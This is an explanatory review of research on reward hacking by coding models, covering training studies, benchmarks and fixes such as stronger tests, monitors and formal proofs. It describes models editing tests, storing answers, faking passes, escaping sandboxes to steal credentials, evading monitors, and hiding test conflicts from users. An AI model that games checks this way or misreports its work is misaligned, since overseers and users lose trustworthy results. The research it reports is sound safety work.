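The model learned to use the tricks. Once it cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores also worsened on all six tests of other misconduct. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, disrupted monitoring, framed colleagues, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. The researchers had not rewarded any of this directly. For comparison, they trained another model on the same tasks while discouraging cheating.

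*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three measures that worked in the study. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was safety training on diverse situations. By contrast, Rogero notes that training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues conclude that the meaning attached to an action during training strongly affects what else the model learns from it.

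### Attempts to repeat the result

The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study in 2026 with two open models, Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, on competition problems with three built-in ways to cheat. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct varied between models and between runs. Even where misconduct was highest, the average score on the six misconduct tests was only about 4% to 12%, mostly from disrupting monitors and framing colleagues.

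Yudelson and Ivanov left out the synthetic documents, so their models had to discover the tricks themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable tests, and both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On tasks designed so that no single trick would always work, both models still found one that did. They replaced system programs such as `bash` with dummies that always report success.

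The trained models also cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, especially coding tasks, but not on all of them. They often tried one trick and gave up. They scored close to zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training.

Both models became misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code, so the difference isn't simply that they can't become misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that training on the synthetic documents may lead a model to treat various tricks as a single trait called reward hacking, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too poorly tuned, particularly for Kimi.

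The developers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling the trained model in very strong terms that it must never cheat. If breaking rules teaches a model that it is bad, this should have increased other misconduct. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, but other misconduct did not increase. This was a weak test of the idea because the phase lasted only about 50 steps and the model never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts they read.

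In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used some of the same tasks to train GPT-OSS 20B. The model's rate of cheating on coding problems with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%. Teaching it a set of rules beforehand, including one against gaming evaluations, did not prevent it from learning to cheat. They also cite a 2026 result in which documents describing cheating as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model learned to cheat. Inoculation may therefore depend on whether the training prompt itself permits cheating.

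In Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

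When there was no clear grader, however, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no signs that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. This result is closer to Yudelson and Ivanov's than to the 2025 study's, although the misconduct was far more serious. In both later studies, rewarding a model for cheating made it cheat more in other situations where it could gain a score. There is weaker evidence, mainly from the 2025 study, that such training also makes a model hostile when there is nothing to gain.

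### Does this apply to honest mistakes?

All of these studies rewarded models for cheating, and none trained a model only on natural false positives such as B and C. Their results on wider misconduct are therefore not direct evidence of what happens when tests accept an honest mistake.

If MacDiarmid and colleagues are right that the meaning of an action matters, honest mistakes should be much less dangerous in this respect. A model that writes the wrong index while trying to compute the median is not breaking a rule or misleading anyone. The reward therefore has no dishonest intention to reinforce, though it may still make the wrong index more common.

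The insecure-code experiments are a reason for some caution, because their training examples were faulty programs, not tricks for passing tests. Those examples are still quite different from a policy's own mistakes, since the models learned them by imitation and might have taken them as deliberate harm to the user. But some natural false positives are also insecure, such as the patch in Rajan's audit that lacked an encryption check. Researchers could settle the question by rewarding only honest mistakes and then running the same misconduct tests.

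### Comparing the companies' figures

The companies count different behaviours. Anthropic defines reward hacking as fooling the training process into giving a high reward "without actually completing the intended task". By that definition, a correct patch copied from the original pull request is a borderline case, but the Qwen team's monitor would flag it. OpenAI uses a related term, reward-seeking, for when a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. That could include writing a correct program because the model expects the grader to check carefully.

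Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4, as quoted by Taucher (2025) on a programming forum, lists "special-casing" as a form of reward hacking and describes it as "writing insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests. Program C is insufficiently general, but it counts as special-casing only if the model wrote it in order to pass the tests, which nobody can determine from the code alone.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The Qwen team's 28.57% is the share of attempts at solvable tasks that passed after a suspicious action, while Anthropic's 37.5% comes from problems that nobody could solve honestly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that rates for released models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% in independent tests by the startup Gray Swan.

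Outsiders can check very little in these reports. The Qwen team used internal versions of its models, and Anthropic's production environments are private. Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models but share the full code for their environments only on request. Companies also choose which training runs to describe, and their published figures can contain errors. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the results for impossible coding tasks in its Claude 4 system card, more than three months after publishing the card.

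## Tests of finished coding agents

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training runs, but they can give its finished agent a task with visible tests and then check whether the program it writes also works on cases those tests don't cover. They can also compare agents from different companies on the same tasks.

### Single features and combined features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

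Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and each of them checks one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

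Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method.

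Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). All the runs also come from the same 30 tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could strongly affect the slope of the trend.

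### A table of answers instead of a compiler

The programs behind the gaps differ a lot, as these examples show.

| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Held-out tests passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, table of answers | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| C compiler by Codex, earlier attempt in the same run | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100 | 35 | 65 |

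In the first case, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up the program it receives in this table and produces code that prints the stored output. It works like program D from the median example, but on a much larger scale.

The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search program discarded it in favor of the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. No training took place, but selecting programs by their visible score had the same effect as using that score as a reward.

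The database is more like program C. Each of its routines works on its own, but they don't share the information they need to work together, so a query that groups rows by a column from a joined table fails. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests here.

### What the gap measures

They nevertheless count any positive gap as reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both suites. But ordinary bugs can also produce a gap, because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program would pass 95% of tests that use one feature but only about 81% of tests that use four, a gap of 14 points without any gaming.

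Weaker models had larger gaps, as we'd expect if the gap mostly reflects inability. But weaker models may also take more shortcuts, so this result alone doesn't show that inability is the main cause. When the researchers classified the programs, few contained deliberate exploits. Far more failed to handle unusual cases or had features that didn't work together.

A further experiment added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap should have closed if the agents had neglected these combinations only because nothing checked them. It fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, a difference of only about three of the task's 11 held-out tests. It grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are hard to implement.

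A compiler that nobody had optimized for SpecBench also did worse on the held-out tests, passing 83.3% of them compared with 97.8% of the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs as its tests. Most of its failures came from compiling invalid programs instead of reporting an error, for example when a program called a two-argument function with three arguments. The suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

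The visible tests played no part in the compiler's development, so gaming them can't explain that gap of 14.5 points. The gap probably also understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the suite that the compiler's developers had used. If the compiler passes all 150, it passes only about 66% of the other 149.

A gap of zero can also be misleading, since a compiler that fails every test has no gap. The gap therefore measures failures that the visible tests miss, whatever their cause, which is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a passing program. The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view of cheating in evaluations. It argues that a valid measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

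### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks to make honest success impossible. In the median task, this would mean either changing `median([8]) == 8` to `median([8]) == 9`, or keeping the original test and adding the second one. Program A would fail both versions.

The researchers instruct the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. They count every pass as cheating because an agent can pass only by breaking these instructions. They built 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that both the reference patch and the unchanged code failed the new tests.

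GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed only three (2.9%) of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value.

On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, counted calls so that the same input could give different results, and changed how Python compares values. In one project, GPT-5 created an object that is equal to any piece of text, much like the always-equal object in Anthropic's training study.

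Stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, the opposite of the pattern in SpecBench. This may be partly because ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, which takes skill. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because an agent must understand a project before it can find a way around its tests.

### How much the instructions matter

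On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the models both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests". They couldn't do both, so some of the cheating under that prompt was a choice between conflicting instructions.

Stricter wording helped less on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help worked much better for OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These rates therefore depend on the setup as well as the model, and a developer who words the task differently could see very different behaviour.

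A coding agent can pass even these tests without deliberately cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, the success rate fell to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes came from programs that tried to allow for unexpected tests. In another case, a test required a database setting that the task said to replace. Opus 4.1 kept the old setting for "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

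### Held-out tests and a judge that reads code

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied how to detect exploits when an honest solution is usually possible. They gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, along with visible tests and a testing script that the agents could edit. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The table gives the results for the 145 problems whose tests were consistent with the task.

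| Outcome (%) | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Heuristic | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Stored answers or changed tests | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Deleted the testing script after passing | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

A heuristic program works for some inputs and guesses for others, for example by solving small cases and always returning 0 for large ones. Clear exploits were rare on these problems. Each agent stored answers for two to four of the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or broke the task's rules.

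The held-out tests were a poor way to find exploits. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Only seven of these were exploits. Three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic programs passed all the visible and held-out tests.

GPT-5 did better as a judge that read the task and the final code. On the 145 consistent problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit, so adding held-out tests helped little. But the comparison includes only 12 known exploits. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked the others, so they could have overlooked an exploit that every method missed.

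The researchers drew the held-out tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, which also explains part of the result. For the task of computing a median, if the held-out tests also used only odd-length lists, they would expose program D but not B or C. SpecBench's held-out tests can reveal more because they check behaviour that the visible tests leave out.

Like the Qwen team's monitor, a judge that looks for exploits would miss honest mistakes such as program B. Judges also catch less cheating in large projects. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods for measuring reward hacking underdeveloped, partly because they often rely on such judges.

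### Newer models

Several evaluations found a high rate of cheating in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in mid-2026. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, detected more cheating by the GPT-5.6 Sol version than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5.

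In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. Three models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 cases. In the other 192, the model could truthfully say that all tests passed, which would give the user no warning.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which a model used an exploit at least once. On SWE-bench Pro, this share rose from 1.92% for GPT-5.1 to 68.27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend, with the largest drops on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the rate was 2.99% for Fable 5.1 and 1.49% for Fable 5, but this difference means little because the percentages match two tasks and one task out of 67.

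The models in that comparison did not all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' histories, so some of the change between generations may reflect how easily an agent could look up the answer. The newest models may also still cheat despite the drop. *CheatBench* (2026) cites a post reporting that Astra and Fable still exploit simple variants of tests from 2025.

The May 2026 revision of EvilGenie adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The exploit rate shows no clear overall trend over time, though it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, so exploits may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

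### Does reinforcement learning raise the rate?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. The tasks can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. Each task also has a version that takes more work to solve honestly but offers the same shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied it instead of searching a 50-megabyte log.

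| Model | Exploits on standard tasks (%) | Exploits on harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The main comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Both start from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitation. Thaman calls the difference in how much they exploit tasks strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that the two training processes differ in other ways. V3's training also included some reinforcement learning, and its technical report describes rewards from test cases. R1-Zero might also exploit tasks more because it wasn't trained on examples of good answers, as V3 was.

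V3's exact rates also need some caution. The published rates for the four types of task range from 0.4% to 0.8%, but with ten instances of six steps for each type, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Including the runs that chain several tasks together doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

Results from other pairs of models are consistent with this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, three of which involve code or a command line. In two of these, the model gets three attempts at a programming problem with one incorrect test. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

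They compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. It was 56% higher in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, far less than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark, though R1 had further training and the tasks were different. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the fact that much of the training used coding problems.

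Some of this increase comes from greater ability. Before the additional training, some models did not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to be able to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cannot tell whether the training rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses the same software for every model and attributes any remaining differences in behaviour to how the models were trained. Even if training explains these differences, a test of the finished model can't separate the effects of pretraining on text, imitation, human feedback and reinforcement learning. Behaviour can also change without further training. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), giving Claude Opus 4.8 a memory of earlier sessions raised the rate at which it modified tests on ImpossibleBench from 21% to 68%.

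Training the same model on different tasks gives better evidence about the cause. Khursheed and colleagues did this with two versions of a model that had learned different sets of rules. After reinforcement learning on SWE-smith tasks, which nobody had deliberately made exploitable, both versions cheated less on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. On the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, one version's cheating rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%. After training that rewarded exploits, the rates were 52% and 13%, respectively.

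This suggests that what the tests reward matters more than whether a developer uses reinforcement learning. Rajan's audit found that SWE-smith's tests accepted some wrong fixes. But in this experiment, training on tests with ordinary faults encouraged cheating far less than training on tests that the researchers had made easy to exploit.

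## Trials of stronger tests and other repairs

The obvious way to stop rewarding program B is to add a test that it fails. Language models can write such tests cheaply, but the tests are often wrong. Other repairs keep the existing tests and change how training uses their results. Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof.

### Checking a new test against two programs

Rajan's repair procedure keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong program fails it. Here are three candidate tests for the median task, with program A as the reference and B as the wrong program.

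| New test | Program A | Program B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([10, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5` | passes | fails | keep |
| `median([5, 5, 5, 5]) == 5` | passes | passes | discard, because it doesn't block B |
| `median([10, 1, 3, 2]) == 3` | fails | fails | discard, because the expected answer is wrong |

The first test also exposes C and D, so in this example it closes all three kinds of gap.

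Rajan tried generating new tests for eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests had accepted wrong patches. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests. The reference patch failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%). Some of the faulty tests that Rajan examined had simple programming errors, such as a wrong import. Another expected a function to decode HTML, though the function is meant to encode it.

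A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In a run that didn't check the tests against the reference patch, the judge marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. In three further runs, the software first discarded tests that the reference patch failed, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases (38%) that execution could settle. In all 16, the wrong patch passed the test as the reference did, so the test didn't reject it.

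The runs with this check repaired at most two of the eight tasks, but this result is weak evidence about the method because a file mix-up had given the test writer different wrong patches from the ones Rajan used to score the repairs.

A later version of the procedure did much better. A second pass through SWE-smith's training data had by then raised the number of known wrong fixes from 60 to 324, and the procedure produced a test that met both conditions for 290 of them. It also did so for all nine wrong fixes found in Open-SWE-Traces. These results show that most known false positives can be blocked, but Rajan didn't train a model with the repaired tests, so they don't show how much a policy would gain.

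A test written for one wrong patch may also catch others. On eight tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, the new tests rejected 31 of 437 patches that had passed before. Twelve were the patches Rajan had already confirmed were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could be wrong too or could be correct patches rejected by mistake.

### When the reference is wrong or too specific

The rule depends on the reference solution being correct. If program C were the reference, the procedure would discard the test that expects 2.5 and could keep the one that expects 3. Some reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP were defective.

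A correct reference can also lead to an unfair test. Program A raises an `IndexError` for an empty list, while D's table lookup would raise a `KeyError`. A test written to catch D could require an `IndexError` and meet both conditions. But the task doesn't cover empty lists, so the test would reject a correct function that raises a different error. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

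Using several correct programs reduces this risk. *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of competition problems with generated tests, checks its test suites against up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem. Youden's index can be calculated from the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Competition websites have thousands of past submissions, whereas an issue in a software project usually has one accepted fix.

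### Training on strengthened tests

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, generated tests for 26,600 competition problems at an average cost of $0.23 each. GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly. It also wrote programs to generate larger random inputs, and others to generate inputs meant to break particular flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search that is too slow. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions, two of which had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

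The tests were measured on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using official verdicts to decide which programs were correct. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Accepted programs that were correct (%) | Correct programs that were accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TACO, an earlier dataset | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Small inputs written by GPT-4o | 42.4 | 92.3 |
| Small inputs and random generators | 64.7 | 92.0 |
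| All of these and inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2 | 91.7 |

The additional inputs nearly doubled the first percentage and lowered the second by only 0.6 points. So when the expected outputs are reliable, tests can reject many more wrong programs without rejecting many more correct ones.

He and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, one with TACO's tests and one with their own stronger tests. On 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, the untrained model solved 38.5% in a single attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, while training with the stronger tests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts, the untrained model solved 56.2%, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1%, and the model trained with the stronger tests solved 64.8%.

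This is weak evidence, because the two trained models differ by less than three problems in the single-attempt results and by eight in the ten-attempt results. TACO's tests also reject more correct programs, and the experiment can't show which kind of error caused the difference. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a later dataset that adds tests built from faulty programs to CodeContests+, for a total of about 200 tests per problem.

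The best evidence so far comes from coding agents. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 17,861 repair tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. A model that saw only the issue then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and at least one earned the full reward on 5,351 tasks (30%). The researchers strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. The reference patch had to pass every new check, and each check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The second condition rules out unfair tests like the one for empty lists.

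They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. Everything else about the tasks was identical.

| Result | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified problems solved (%) | 55.5 (best score up to step 350) | 59.1 (at step 200) |
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 (%) | 40.9 | 29.0 |

The model trained on the original tests appeared to master more tasks but solved fewer new problems than the model trained on the new tests. Liu and colleagues use the gap in mastery to estimate how much of the first model's success was false. Some of the gap could also come from new tests that reject correct patches, but the researchers don't measure how often this happens in this comparison.

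The 3.6-point lead amounts to about 17 of the 483 evaluation problems, and most of the comparisons use a single training run. Still, the strengthened version led at every step compared. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some wrong patches, which would, if anything, favor the model trained on weak tests.

This effect looks much larger than the one Zhang found with MBPP's extra tests. One reason may be that every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while Zhang's check flagged fewer than a third of the tasks. Another may be that the training software permanently removes a task once all eight rollouts in a group pass. With weak tests, wrong patches can trigger this removal, and the model then loses a task it hasn't learned to solve. A developer who keeps every task in training might gain less from stronger tests.

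The researchers also repaired 1,233 tasks without changing the tests. The tests required something that the issue didn't mention, so they rewrote the issue to include it. This reduces false negatives, but it works only if the added requirement is reasonable.

### Training the test writer with the coder

A fixed test suite can become too weak as the policy improves, so some researchers train a test-writing model alongside the coding model. In UTRL, one model writes tests to catch the other's bugs, and the other learns to pass them. According to Bruches and colleagues, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test-writing model on increasingly difficult buggy programs and scores it by the same two conditions that Rajan uses.

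CURE, introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses one model for both jobs. For each task, the model writes several programs and several tests, and the software runs every program on every test. The reward for a test is

reward = *c* × *W* − *F*

where *W* is the number of wrong programs, *F* is the number of wrong programs that pass the test, and *c* is 1 if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. (In the published formula, the term for *c* multiplies over all programs, which would make *c* × *W* always zero. It makes sense only if the product is over the correct ones.)

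CURE doesn't need a reference solution, but it needs labels showing which programs are correct. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that CURE takes these labels from existing tests. The table shows the formula's results for programs A to E, first with accurate labels and then with labels from the original three median tests, which classify A, B, C and D as correct.

| Generated test | Reward with accurate labels | Reward with labels from the three tests |
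|---|---|---|
| `median([10, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5` | 4 | 0 |
| `median([5, 5, 5, 5]) == 5` | 1 | −1 |
| `median([10, 1, 3, 2]) == 3` | −1 | 0 |
| `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` | 1 | 1 |

The most useful test earns by far the highest reward when the labels are accurate, but nothing when they come from the weak suite. In that case, the highest reward goes to a copy of a test already in the suite. The model would learn to write tests that agree with the old ones, so the gap would remain. UTRL instead uses reference programs during training, which avoids this problem if they are correct.

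Running many programs on many tests takes a lot of computation. Bruches and colleagues' model RM-RF predicts a test's quality from the code alone, including its effect on coverage and mutation score. This could help developers choose which tests to run first. But Zhao and colleagues found that coverage and mutation score are poor indicators of which of a model's test suites catch real bugs, so even perfect predictions would miss many weak suites. RM-RF is also a learned judge, and Rajan's results show that such a judge can often be wrong about a test.

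### Attacking the checker before training

*Fuzzing* means giving software many unusual inputs to find its bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applies this to the software that computes the reward. The inputs are programs that are wrong in known ways, such as containing the answers to the visible tests, printing the expected text instead of returning it, or using the wrong function name.

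In a trial with 100 wrong programs for simple tasks such as reversing a string, a deliberately weak checker accepted 55. Requiring the correct return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. In a second trial, with four tasks in the style of HumanEval, the weak checker accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the strict one rejected them all and accepted the four correct ones.

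These zeros are unsurprising, because Ray designed the strict checkers with the same types of error in mind. Ray warns that a strict checker can reject correct programs, but the set of 100 contained no correct programs, so it couldn't show whether the stricter checker did this. Ray didn't train a language model with either checker.

Fuzzing is best at finding faults in the checking software that let the same trick earn reward on every task. These faults are the most dangerous kind in training. Fuzzing would easily find program D, but it would find B or C only if someone included programs with those particular mistakes, which differ from task to task.

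### Correcting for known error rates

If developers can't fix the tests, they may still be able to estimate how often the tests are wrong. Cai and colleagues propose a correction that replaces the reward *r* with

corrected reward = (*r* − FPR) / J

If the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, J is 0.7. A program that passes gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and one that fails gets −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for a correct program (0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29) and 0 for a wrong one (0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29), as intended.

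Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction completely, because its normalization gives the same advantages with or without it. The researchers therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected values directly in the update.

The correction becomes unstable when J is small, and false positive rates are hard to measure. A second version needs only the false negative rate. It weights passing programs by that rate (0.1 in this example) and failing programs by that rate minus 1 (−0.9). Correct programs then get an average weight of zero, and wrong ones get −0.7. Cai and colleagues report that both versions improve training, mainly on mathematics, and that the second is more stable when errors are frequent.

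Neither version can distinguish A from B, because A and B both always pass the three median tests. The errors here depend on what a program contains, and in such cases the method corrects only the average error, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Neither the method nor an execution mask closes any of the gaps in the tests.

### Penalizing detected exploits

Developers can also leave the tests unchanged and add a monitor that looks for exploits, as the Qwen team did for its coding agents. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways to use a monitor. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let a solution replace `run_tests()`, the function that checks it. The prompt included the function's name but did not mention the loophole. All the models trained without countermeasures found it, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and ended up exploiting it in about 79%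 of their answers.

One countermeasure subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that a monitor flags, and another, called screening, leaves those answers out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced exploits to about 0% and screening reduced them to 0.9%. Both models trained with these countermeasures also wrote slightly better code than a model trained without the loophole.

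A perfect monitor isn't realistic, because it uses the full set of LeetCode tests to decide whether an answer is correct. A developer who has those tests could protect them and use them as the reward. The researchers therefore also tried less accurate monitors, with three training runs for each.

- When they reversed 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, the penalty still prevented exploits in two of three runs. The average rate was 15%.
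- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but using it for penalties kept exploits at 0%.
- A language model used as a judge was only about 50% accurate. It flagged most exploits along with many honest answers, so penalties still reduced exploits but coding ability suffered. With screening, two of three runs learned the exploit.

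A penalty can be too small to work. In these experiments, the penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, so an exploit that the monitor caught scored about the same as a wrong answer, while one that it missed received the full reward. Exploiting the loophole could therefore still score higher on average than answering incorrectly, especially on problems the model rarely solved.

Some models may also have learned to avoid detection. In one run, answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In the runs that ended in widespread exploits, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training.

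The researchers also tried inoculation prompting. The instruction that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most, and results varied widely between runs. They measured whether the model kept using the exploit, whereas Anthropic's earlier study measured whether cheating led to other misconduct.

None of these methods would help with B or C, which don't replace the checking function. A monitor that also looked for stored answers could catch D.

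### Proofs instead of tests

Tests check a sample of inputs, whereas *formal verification* can cover them all. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, a developer writes conditions that the input must meet (`requires`) and conditions that the result must meet (`ensures`). An automatic prover then tries to show that the result meets the `ensures` conditions for every input that meets the `requires` conditions.

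If the conditions for the median task fully defined the median, B, C, D and E would have no valid proof. The prover would check B's line for even lengths even though no test runs it, and C would fail because it lacks the calculation for even lengths. A proof therefore closes all three gaps, but only for the property stated in the conditions.

Suppose the condition requires only that the result lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. Program A meets it, but so do C and E. E would therefore earn the full reward, although it was the only program the original tests rejected. B fails only because it reads past the end of a two-number list, and D only because its table lacks most lists.

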